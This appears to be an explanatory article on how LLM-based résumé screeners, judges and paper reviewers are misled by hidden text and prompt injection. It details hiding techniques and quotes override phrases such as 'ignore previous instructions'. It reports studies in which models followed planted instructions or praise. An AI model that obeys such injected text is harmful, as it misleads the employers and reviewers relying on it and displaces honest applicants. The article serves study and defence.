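# How automated decision systems can be misled by the text, images and reports they read

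## How automated systems turn text, images and reports into decisions

An automated decision system is software that turns inputs into a choice, such as accept, rank, buy, sell or remove, with little or no human review of each case. Email providers use such systems to filter spam, employers to sort job applications, shops to order search results, trading firms to react to news, and online platforms to take down posts. A signal is any text, image or report that the system uses as evidence. Many newer systems interpret signals with a large language model (LLM), a model that reads and produces text and that people can instruct in plain words. Often an AI model has also written, drawn, summarised or scored the signal, as when an applicant drafts a résumé with an AI tool, hoping the employer's AI tool will rank it highly.

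The people who supply the text, images and reports usually have a stake in the decision. A job applicant wants an interview, and a seller wants the top place in the search results. Both can shape what they submit so that the software misreads it and decides in their favour. How they can do this depends on how the system processes the material.

### From a PDF to an interview list

Most decision systems collect material, extract usable data from it, interpret that data, decide by some rule, and act. The example below follows a résumé through these five steps. It combines parts of several published systems because none of them covers all five.

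During collection, an applicant for an IT support job uploads a two-column PDF, and the employer's recruiting software stores it with the other applications.

Extraction from a PDF takes work because the file holds strings of characters with coordinates, and sometimes pictures of text, in no guaranteed reading order. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the parser that Alibaba runs in its human-resources platform. The parser takes the strings and coordinates from the file, then renders each page as an image and runs optical character recognition (OCR, software that turns pictures of letters into text) on the areas for which the file supplied no strings. About 20% of résumés have columns or other layouts that break the usual reading order, so an object detector marks out the blocks and the program sorts them into a single numbered sequence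 of lines. A small LLM then extracts the contact details, jobs and education. A final check discards any job whose employer and title do not appear in the source text.

That check catches entries the model invented, but not an employer the applicant made up. The procedure, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, uses OCR only on areas without strings, so it doesn't compare the strings with what a person would see on the page.

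To interpret the résumés, the software gives them to a model along with the job description. *ConFit v3* (2026), a research system that matches résumés to jobs, prompts an LLM to summarise the job, check each résumé against the mandatory criteria, compare the candidates and rank them from best to worst. The decision can then be a line of ordinary code, such as "invite the top five". The software acts on it by sending five invitations and a rejection to the IT support applicant, who came sixth.

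### Four kinds of system

The interpretation step varies most between systems. A classifier takes one item and returns a label from a fixed list. For example, a spam filter labels an email "spam" or "legitimate", usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold.

An LLM judge takes a task, some criteria and one or two pieces of work, and returns a score or a preference between the two, often with comments. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a framework for résumé screening, adds a few labelled sample résumés to the prompt so that the model can compare the new résumé with them.

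A ranker puts a whole pool of items in order. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two LLMs one IT support job description and ten synthetic résumés in each round, and asked for a strict ranking from 1 to 10. An applicant's rank depends on the other nine résumés, unlike a score from a judge that assesses résumés one at a time.

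An agent starts from a goal, finds its own material and returns actions, such as opening a page, filling in a form or making a payment. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, describes an agent that has to find the cheapest airline and then buy the tickets. Each action can bring in new pages that strangers wrote, so an agent may go through the five steps many times before it finishes one job.

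### Task and evidence in one stream of text

Systems that rely on an LLM have a weakness that older classifiers lack, which comes from the way a developer's program joins pieces of text to build the prompt. In *ConFit v3*, the rules for judging candidates come first, then the résumés, then the request to rank them, so the applicants' words sit between two sets of instructions. The LLM receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It repeatedly computes a likely next token from everything that came before, until the answer is complete.

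Databases have a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database can never run the data. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs have no equivalent cure, because there is no separate channel for instructions inside the model. His example is a recruiter's system that asks an LLM to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it.

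Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to prioritise their own instructions, or scan for attempts at manipulation. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has no such distinction built in. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully remove the problem. He bases this judgement on how current LLMs work and offers no proof, but it explains why he advises developers to plan for the attacks that get through.

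### Four points of attack

A short formula helps to locate where a manipulation does its work:

d = g(m(e(x)))

The submitted material is x. The function e extracts text, fields or pixels from it, m interprets the result as a label, a score or a place in an order, and g applies the rule that produces the decision d. For the IT support applicant, x is the PDF, e(x) is the numbered text with its fields, m(e(x)) is sixth place, and g is "invite the top five". In an LLM system m also receives the task, joined to e(x) in the same prompt. An outside attacker typically controls only x, yet through x can affect what the system extracts, what it perceives, what it obeys and what it believes. (The last two words are shorthand for effects on the output, with no claim about a mind behind it.)

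An attack on extraction makes the extracted content, e(x), differ from what a person sees. The simplest case is white text on a white page, which the parser copies but the recruiter never notices.

Perception errors occur in m and mostly involve images. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often in ways people can't see, so that a model misreads it. The classifier assigns the wrong label even though extraction preserved every pixel. The same kind of error can affect a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text.

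When a model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads in a single stream, it can obey instructions in either. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that material so that the model follows them instead of doing the user's task.

Information injection misleads a system without giving it instructions, by planting false or slanted evidence that the system is built to act on. In 2013, for example, a false tweet about explosions at the White House briefly pushed down share prices. In such cases e, m and g may all work as designed. Schlichtkrull shows how similar planted information and planted commands can be with two imaginary web pages, both selling an airline ticket for £100. The first tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, and the second promises a 90% refund after three days. A detector of planted commands could catch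 the first, but the refund offer is an ordinary sentence that may or may not be true. The developer cannot simply make the agent disregard such offers, because the agent is meant to find good ones.

Many real attempts target two of these points at once. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, studied résumés from the recruiting-software company hireEZ and found hidden text meant to influence screening in about 1% of them. Over 90% of this text contained no instruction, only content such as lists of skills, so it targeted both extraction and belief. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because of how the screening pipeline works. Screening software often starts by splitting a résumé into fields and matching keywords. A hidden "Hire Me" probably gets lost in that step, while a hidden "Python" goes into the skills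 field and counts. They could not test this explanation because their data did not record who got an interview.

### Why an attacker differs from noise

Honest inputs contain errors too. Scans come out blurred and applicants misspell the names of programming languages, which can help or hurt the applicant. These errors occur without regard to the decision, so a developer can estimate fairly well how often the system will fail by testing it on enough ordinary cases. That estimate no longer holds when an attacker chooses a change for its effect on the decision.

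Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, put this into mathematics for a naive Bayes spam filter. Such a filter gives every word a weight, positive if the word is commoner in spam and negative if it is commoner in honest mail, adds up the weights and blocks the message when the total passes a threshold. Call the amount by which a spam message exceeds the threshold its gap. If change i costs the spammer cᵢ and lowers the total by Δᵢ, the spammer looks for the set of changes that

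minimises Σ cᵢ subject to Σ Δᵢ ≥ gap,

and makes them only if the total cost is less than the gain from getting through. Random error has no reason to solve this problem, and the spammer has every reason to. Nor does it help enough to keep updating the filter for gradual changes in the mail, Dalvi and colleagues point out, because methods of that sort do not allow for changes that depend on the filter itself.

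Spammers had discovered on their own that they could pad their messages with innocent words. Dalvi and colleagues simulated this with 2,412 honest messages and 481 spam messages, letting the spammer add up to 20 words to each spam message. The plain filter missed 94 spam messages before the additions and all 481 after them. A filter that anticipated the spammer's best move missed only 93, but the calculation assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer knew the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic and showed that a spammer can succeed with much less. If the filter adds up weights in this way, a spammer who can only send test messages and see which ones pass can find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of word changes, using a manageable number of tests. In a companion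 study on Hotmail messages, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) found that adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, while adding words common in ordinary writing and rare in spam worked well as a disguise. They also compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which sets its weights differently and let through 31% less spam when there was no attack. The maximum entropy filter was easier to beat once the attacker could send test messages. Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective, and in preliminary trials it brought both filters back to roughly their old performance.

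### Measuring attacks and errors

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and results mean little without it. Zhang and colleagues assume an applicant who wants a better result, controls everything in the PDF, and knows that employers use automated screening but not which parser or prompt they use. What the attacker knows can make a large difference by itself. Lowd and Meek's attacker had to add 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter without sending any test messages, but only 29 words after sending about 62,000 test messages.

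The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the manipulation changed the output in a way the study counts as success. In the simulation by Dalvi and colleagues, the filter blocked 387 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and none of those 387 after it, a rate of 100%. The rate therefore depends on how a study defines success. Baxi and colleagues count any rise in rank, so a move from ninth to eighth counts as much as a move from sixth to first. They added one sentence of praise to a single résumé in a pool of five stronger and five weaker candidates. With DeepSeek-V3.2, which newer models have since replaced, stronger candidates rose in 59.2% of rounds and weaker ones in 41.0%, but the weaker ones gained 3.0 places on average and the stronger ones 1.5. The study did not model an interview list, so neither figure shows how many applicants would have reached one.

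The false-positive rate is the share of honest inputs that a detector wrongly flags. The plain spam filter flagged 2 of the 2,412 honest messages, or 0.08%. A detector that hardly ever flags anything will also have a low rate, so the rate should be compared with the number of attacks caught. Zhang and colleagues ran existing prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden manipulation. The precision and recall they report imply that PromptArmor wrongly flagged about 5 of the 9,900 honest résumés but caught only 7 of the 100 manipulated ones, while DataSentinel caught 87 but wrongly flagged well over 9,000 honest résumés.

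The problem is worse when manipulation is rare. If one résumé in every hundred is manipulated, a detector that catches all of them but has a false-positive rate of 1% will flag 99 honest applicants for every 100 manipulated résumés it catches.

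## Hidden text that software reads and people do not see

A recruiter's software reads white text on a white page, but the recruiter doesn't see it, because a PDF viewer and a text extractor process the same file differently. The viewer follows drawing commands that place shapes at coordinates on the page. The extractor converts character codes into letters, which it can usually do without analyzing the shapes. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, point out that this separation is deliberate. It lets people search a document, copy from it and use accessibility tools. But the format is older than LLMs, and its standard doesn't require the extracted text to match the visible page.

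Zhang and colleagues, who studied the hireEZ résumés, list four ways to hide text in a PDF. An applicant can match the text's colour to the background, shrink it to a point or less, put it behind an image or beyond the page's visible edge, or place it on a layer that viewers don't display. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden prompts, gives the example of a cropped PDF, where text outside the crop stays in the file but isn't displayed.

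A PDF can also mislead software even when every word on the page is visible. Its fonts contain a drawing for each character code, and often a separate table that maps each code to a letter for searching and copying. If the table doesn't match the drawings, software that extracts the text gets a different word from the one a person sees. A filter that looks for hidden text won't detect the mismatch.

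Liu and Ming collected 25 differences of these kinds and tested them on 16 PDF-processing tools and seven commercial LLM services, using harmless false statements. Each difference affected at least one tool, and each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them. The software that prepared the PDF for the model mattered more than the model itself. The same model could receive different text through a developer interface than through a web chat, so an employer who tests a model one way can't assume the result holds for the other.

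They also define faithful extraction. As before, e(x) is the content extracted from a document x. Let V(x) be the claims that a person can read on the page. The extraction is sound if e(x) contains no task-relevant claim that is missing from V(x) or contradicts it. White text makes an extraction unsound by adding such claims. The extraction is complete if e(x) includes every claim in V(x) that would change the outcome.

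Look-alike characters mostly cause software to miss text it should find. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, has separate numbers for the Latin letter "a" and a Cyrillic letter that looks the same in most fonts. If someone swaps one for the other in a banned word, readers won't notice, but a moderation filter that searches for the exact word will miss it.

### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

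In a May 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues ran their detector on two sets of résumés. The first held 83,277 résumés from hireEZ's applicant-matching product, dated July 2024 to November 2025, and the detector flagged 993 of them (1.19%). The second held 113,405 from several employers' applicant-tracking systems, dated July 2019 to December 2025, and the detector flagged 1,037 (0.91%). In total, it flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

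Among the flagged résumés, 90.5% in the matching set and 95.7% in the tracking set contained hidden data with no instruction. Applicants most often hid lists of skills, while others hid invented work experience, certificates or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Some of this text dates from 2019, before LLM screening was common, so applicants were probably aiming at keyword searches.

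The instructions were cruder than one might expect from the academic literature. About 60% combined several tactics, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and then praising the candidate, and roughly 28% were bare demands like "Hire Me". The researchers found none of the strange-looking strings that attackers can produce by optimising text against a particular model. Instructions were more common in the newer matching set than in the tracking set, which may be a sign of growth, but the comparison is weak because the two sets also come from different sources.

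The study's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, but the body reports a jump in 2024 followed by a fall. In the tracking set, the share of manipulated résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the matching set, the share fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Only the estimated number of manipulated résumés in the matching set kept growing, because the total number of résumés grew faster than the share fell.

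Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the jump and that fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation. A fall would also appear if some applicants had switched to hiding methods the detector misses.

### How the two detectors work

The main detector, called the Hybrid Cascade Detector, starts with fixed visual rules and makes four checks on each piece of text in the PDF:

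- whether the font is too small to read, for example below 4 points
- whether the text colour is too close to the background colour
- whether the pixels in that region, once rendered, are almost uniform
- whether the region contains almost no ink where there should be letters

About 2% of résumés fail at least one check. An LLM then reads only the suspicious excerpts and labels each one as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. One excerpt labelled as manipulation is enough to flag the résumé.

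The other detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, renders every page as an image and separately extracts all the text. A vision-language model compares the two versions, lists any text missing from the images, and judges whether someone hid it on purpose. Because this method doesn't rely on a list of hiding methods, it could catch a trick that nobody has written a rule for, but long documents cause errors and delays.

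Both detectors used GPT-5, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Zhang and colleagues compared them on the 62,029 résumés from the matching set that both processed successfully. The other quarter of the set failed mainly because the page comparison timed out, usually on unusually long résumés, so the results provide little evidence about those. The researchers then checked a sample by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Manipulation confirmed |
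|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The cascade detector raised 793 flags, 517 of which the page comparison also raised. Counting all 517 shared flags and 60% of the other 276 as correct gives about 683 correct flags, or a precision of 86.1%. The page comparison raised 602 flags, of which 558 were correct, or 92.7%. The cascade detector's false alarms were mostly decorative text, leftover watermarks and oddly formatted headers. The page comparison's false alarms often came from the VLM misclassifying visible text as hidden.

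The researchers chose the cascade for the full count because it took 1.35 seconds and cost a hundredth of a cent per résumé, while the page comparison took almost 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents. If the cascade's precision was the same in both datasets, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flags are real, which lowers the prevalence to 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call their estimate a conservative lower bound because the detector must also miss some cases, though it is hard to say how many. Even if 3% of the unflagged résumés contained hidden text, a random sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of containing none, and 3% of 61,151 is over 1,800 résumés, more than twice as many as the two detectors flagged. Outsiders cannot repeat the count because privacy and contractual restrictions prevent the release of the résumés. hireEZ took part in the research and uses both detectors in its products.

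### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 95% of manipulated résumés and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If 1% of 10,000 résumés are manipulated, there are 100 manipulated résumés and 9,900 honest ones. The detector correctly flags 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900. The share of flags that are right is

95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 32%.

About two out of three flagged applicants have done nothing wrong, even though both error rates look small. At the 0.67% prevalence in the tracking set in late 2025, that share would be about three in four.

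Detecting every manipulated résumé raises the share of correct flags only to 34%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% instead raises it to 83%, because nearly all the résumés are honest. The hand-checked figures imply that the cascade detector is close to the lower rate, having wrongly flagged about 110 of some 61,300 honest résumés, or 0.18%.

Even then, an employer who automatically rejected every flagged applicant would be wrong in about 14 of every 100 cases, sometimes because of a template the applicant had downloaded. A flag is a good reason for a person to read the file before deciding whether to reject the applicant.

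### Hidden instructions on the web

Web pages offer more places to hide text. Browsers don't display comments in a page's code, most of its metadata, or the HTTP headers that a server sends before the page. The page's styling can also hide ordinary text by turning off its display, shrinking it, matching its color to the background, or moving it off the screen.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for such instructions at 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for 3,963 known phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. That left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Results from two services that index internet-connected machines brought the total to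 15,387.

About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, and more than half of the total were in HTTP headers. A header can affect a model only if the program that fetches the page for it passes the header on. In the displayed part of the page, low contrast was the most common way of hiding text, with 2,397 cases. However, the researchers counted any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 to 1, and people can still read some of it.

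Most of the instructions were written for purposes other than getting a favorable decision. The largest group was meant to make AI software produce garbage, and many others were meant to protect personal data or copyright, or to expose bots. About a tenth were written to promote a product or site, or to get a citation or a good review, and 48 promoted job candidates.

In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise pages that contained such instructions. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models when they received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows, for instance, that a sentence came from a comment.

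Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) covers several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. Google searched the pages for certain phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often security articles that quoted the phrases to explain them. Detections in the malicious category, which covers data theft and destruction, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. Google put attempts to make AI assistants promote a business in a separate category, for which it gave no trend.

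In the same week, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten live cases found by the security company Forcepoint, some aimed at agents that can make payments. The site owners had put the instructions in comments, metadata and text hidden by styling, and in one case in plain view. Sewani thinks the shared wording across sites suggests organised tooling, whereas Google mostly found individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. In the larger measurement by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, but organised tooling and people copying one another would both produce that pattern.

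All three searches relied on phrases addressed to an AI, so they would miss hidden data such as a list of skills or a product claim. The web figures therefore can't show whether hidden data is rarer on websites than in job applications.

### A hidden instruction in a court filing

In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut Superior Court case, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion on 24 July 2026 that contained tiny white text. According to the decision, which Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes, the hidden text directed any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the filing and to work towards reversing the clerk's refusal of an earlier request. The plaintiff had repeated the text under the heading and at the end.

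Bush and Gray (2026) recount in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader found the hidden instruction without a detector, when he noticed unusual white space while reviewing the documents on paper. He ordered the plaintiff to explain himself, and the plaintiff hid more messages in his next filings. At the hearing, the plaintiff said that the original instruction was an audit of the court's AI systems and that the later messages were a joke.

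Spader compared the hidden text to an improper ex parte communication, according to Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge*. Such a message reaches the court without the other side knowing about it or being able to answer. On 6 August he withdrew the plaintiff's access to electronic filing, so the plaintiff must file any further documents on paper at the clerk's office. Bush and Gray believe this is the first US decision to penalise a prompt injection aimed at a court. A Brazilian court had already fined two lawyers for hiding white text in a petition, according to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections*. Some researchers have also hidden instructions to reviewers in their papers.

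Spader wrote in the decision that he had used Gemini to translate a foreign ruling and AI features of the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities. This contradicts an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), which states that the court does not use AI. None of these accounts describes an AI tool acting on the plaintiff's motion, so the case is evidence of an attempt but not of a successful attack.

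### What reading the rendered page removes

The judge's remedy also works as a technical defence, because white letters leave no ink on paper. Software can do the same by rendering each page as an image, reading the image with OCR or a VLM, and using only that text. This removes words in the background colour, beyond the page edge or on hidden layers. It also works against fonts that display a different letter from the one stored in the file, because the software reads the same shapes a person sees. On the web, it leaves out comments, metadata and headers. OCR set up for English will often read a look-alike letter as the ordinary one.

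This protection lasts only while the software reads the image. Liu and Ming found that a commercial web chat ignored the text extracted from short PDFs but read the planted content in longer ones, possibly because it switched to text extraction. The Alibaba résumé parser that Zhu and colleagues describe applies OCR only to areas without text strings, so it would still read white text. Faint or tiny print is a borderline case, because software can detect marks that a hurried reader would overlook.

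Reading only the rendered page also discards the evidence that someone tried to cheat. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions in PDFs, warns that a detector that relies only on OCR may miss hidden content in the file, and one that inspects only the embedded text may miss an attack in the rendered pixels. An employer who wants to detect attempts as well as block them has to compare the embedded text with the rendered page.

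Rendering a document makes the extracted text match the visible text, but it doesn't prevent manipulation in plain view. An applicant who doesn't know Python can still list it in black text in the skills section, and rendering can't test whether the claim is true. A visible instruction, such as the command in Forcepoint's collection, would also survive rendering and join the developer's instructions in the prompt, where the model could follow it.

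It does give a recruiter who opens the résumé a chance to notice the claim and ask about it at interview. A system that rejects or invites applicants without human review loses that advantage.

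## Instructions and cues that change a model's score

What an embedded instruction does to an applicant's score, once it has reached the prompt, depends on how the model produces scores.

### How a judge produces a score

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, sort LLM judges by how many pieces of work they assess together. A pointwise judge scores one item, a pairwise judge chooses between two, and a listwise judge ranks three or more. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, write the pointwise and pairwise cases as

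s = M(P₁, r) and p = M(P₂, rₐ, r_b),

where M is the model, P₁ and P₂ are the prompts, and the r's are the responses under assessment. The result s is a score, typically from 1 to 10, and p is the preferred response.

The model generates its score as text. After processing the prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose "7" gets 50% and "8" gets 40%, and the program picks the more likely one. Any phrase in the submission that shifts six percentage points from "7" to "8" raises the score. Li and colleagues define the attacker's aim as finding a response that maximises the probability of the top score or a verdict in its favour. Commands can shift these probabilities, and so can wording that contains no command.

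### Cues that contain no command

Some judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, which researchers call position bias. Li and colleagues therefore run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped. A judge that always picks the first answer will then choose a different answer each time, which reveals the bias but doesn't tell the developer which answer is better.

A paper's tone and length can also affect its score. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, summarise an audit in which researchers gave an AI reviewer papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR and varied each paper's framing and how confident it sounded. Small changes repeatedly moved the scores. The weaknesses listed in the audit include deferring to authority, preferring longer text and tending to give way when authors argue back. The audit covered only one reviewer model, so the size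 of these effects elsewhere is uncertain.

Praise can raise a résumé's rank about as much as a command. In the résumé-ranking experiments by Baxi and colleagues, one of ten equally qualified applicants added a sentence calling the candidate exceptionally well qualified. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that résumé up by 4.2 places on average, compared with 4.1 when the sentence instead ordered the model to put the candidate above all others. GPT-4o-mini moved the résumé up by 0.6 places for the praise and 2.4 for the command. A filter that looks only for commands would have missed the sentence that worked best on DeepSeek.

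### Hidden text in a résumé benchmark

In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in 12 configurations, running some models at more than one reasoning setting. They used 150 pairs of jobs and candidates from real LinkedIn data. The model labelled each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack counted as successful if it raised the label by at least one level.

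The researchers hid four kinds of text in the résumés. A direct instruction described the candidate to the model as a strong match. Keyword lists repeated terms from the job description, and false experience described an invented job that fitted it. The fourth kind stated that the employer had relaxed its requirements, without changing the candidate's qualifications. The table gives success rates for six of the configurations, averaged over four positions of the hidden text in the résumé.

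| Model | Direct instruction | Keywords | False experience | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

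The announcement about relaxed requirements succeeded more than 80% of the time in four of the 12 configurations, probably because a notice inside the résumé can pass for part of the job description. Keyword lists did worst on most models. The lists hidden in the hireEZ résumés may have counted when skills were extracted into a separate field, a step the benchmark doesn't include.

Nearly every attack worked on GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini when they were set to minimal reasoning. Mu and colleagues suggest that this may come from OpenAI's safety training, which focuses on whether the model's output is harmful. A job rating is harmless in itself, so the model has no reason to refuse. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average success rate of attacks on GPT-5 mini fell from about 95% to 21% when the model reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

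Text in résumé fields such as the candidate's name or location was most effective in six configurations, and text at the end of the résumé was most effective in four.

These success rates can be hard to interpret when the right label is a matter of opinion. Three people with hiring experience labelled 61 of the pairs and all agreed on only 20, including 19 where they judged that the candidate was not a match. Without an attack, the models gave 5.3% of these 19 a better label. With hidden text, they did so in 42.2% of trials, averaged over all models and attacks.

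### What the résumé defences cost honest applicants

The simplest defence in the benchmark was one extra sentence in the employer's prompt, telling the model to label anyone who tries to cheat as no match. Mu and colleagues also trained a model to notice foreign instructions, a method they call Foreign Instruction Detection through Separation (FIDS). They inserted an unrelated instruction at a random point in each of 10,000 ordinary exchanges and taught the model to point it out. Most of the instructions were harmless, so the model couldn't just learn to recognise malicious wording.

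| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Honest applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Extra sentence | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| FIDS | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

The extra sentence cut attack success by 10.1 percentage points and raised false rejections by 12.5 points. More than a quarter of the honest applicants who would have passed no longer did, and with both defences the share was over 40%. Some of the protection may simply come from the judge giving everyone fewer good labels.

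The extra sentence barely reduced the success rate of the announcement about relaxed requirements, from 80.9% to 80.7%. FIDS reduced it to 54.6%, and the two together reduced it to 41.1%. A rule against cheating helps only if the model recognises the cheating, and a change to the job's requirements looks like information from the employer.

These figures probably describe one small model, because 46.2% is also the acceptance rate the study gives for Qwen3 8B without extended reasoning. The extra sentence worked much better on some other models. When the hidden text was at the end of the résumé, the sentence cut the text's success rate from 50.5% to 2.1% on GPT-4o mini, and from 90.3% to 47.1% on GPT-5 at minimal reasoning. The study's figures for false rejections don't cover those models, so an employer would have to measure false rejections on them before using the sentence.

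### When many applicants do the same

Mu and colleagues changed one résumé at a time. In their June 2026 study, Baxi and colleagues also put the same sentence into several résumés in a pool of ten. When DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked equally qualified applicants, the average gain from the sentence shrank steadily as more résumés carried it. Once about 80% did, almost none rose in rank. GPT-4o-mini followed the same pattern for the command but barely reacted to the praise, however many résumés carried it.

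A little arithmetic explains much of this. A ranking has a fixed number of places, so one applicant can rise only if others fall. If k of N applicants add the sentence,

k × (their average gain) = (N − k) × (the others' average loss).

When one applicant in ten gained 4.2 places, the other nine lost about half a place each. If a judge ranked every résumé with the sentence ahead of every résumé without it, the average rank of the k applicants who added it, in a pool of N, would improve from (N + 1)/2 to (k + 1)/2, a gain of (N − k)/2 places. In a pool of ten, the gain would be 4.5 places if one applicant added the sentence (close to what DeepSeek produced), 1 place if eight did, and zero if all ten did.

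Despite the collapse, an applicant could still lose out by omitting the sentence. Baxi and colleagues measured gains against a pool in which nobody had added it. With the imaginary judge, an applicant who adds the sentence ranks 4.5 places higher on average than they would without it, however many others use it. Each applicant would therefore have a reason to add it, even though nobody gains once everyone has. The study didn't test this choice, and real models may react less strongly when most résumés contain the same praise.

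Differences in experience limited the effect of praise more than the effect of commands. In a pool of five stronger and five weaker candidates, a weaker candidate who added the command rose 6.5 places on average with DeepSeek and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, as in the hireEZ sample, most pools of ten would have no such résumés and nearly all the rest would have only one, which is when hidden text helps a candidate most. The experiment used one job description and treated years of experience as the only difference in quality, so the number of places gained could be quite different in other settings.

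### Hidden prompts in research papers

Authors of research papers have a similar opportunity when reviewers pass their work to a chatbot, which many conferences forbid. In 2025, at least 17 preprints (papers that authors post online, often before peer review) turned out to contain invisible instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews, according to Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*

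Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, tested whether such text works. They added tiny white text to 26 papers that ICLR had rejected and uploaded the PDFs to ChatGPT by hand. Four researchers had written the review requests, and the team ran each request ten times per paper. GPT-4o gave the unaltered papers an average of 7.9 out of 10, which is high for rejected papers. Hidden text that expressed a preference for acceptance and asked for the highest scores raised the average to 9.8. A version that cast the model as a reviewer who wanted the paper accepted raised it to 9.0.

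Yet when the same team tried five hidden prompts from real preprints on GPT-4o with two of the papers, the prompts had no measurable effect on the ratings.

Bonifazi and colleagues also found mixed results in a larger sample of 400 papers, half accepted and half rejected, from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. On every page, they placed a request of several sentences in white text asking for strong acceptance. The request led GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash to give more high scores, but Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no noticeable increase. In one case, GPT-4o mini detected the request and gave the paper a 1.

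| Study | Model | Hidden text | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collu and colleagues | GPT-4o, 26 papers | Tailored request for top scores | 7.9 to 9.8 |
| Collu and colleagues | o3, 2 papers | Same request | 6.4 to 9.4 |
| Collu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2 papers | Same request, adapted to Gemini | 7.2 to 7.8 |
| Collu and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2 papers | Five prompts from real preprints | No measurable change |
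| Bonifazi and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, 400 papers | Request for strong acceptance | More high scores, with one drop to 1 |
| Bonifazi and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 400 papers | Same request | No noticeable increase |

### Why the peer-review results differ

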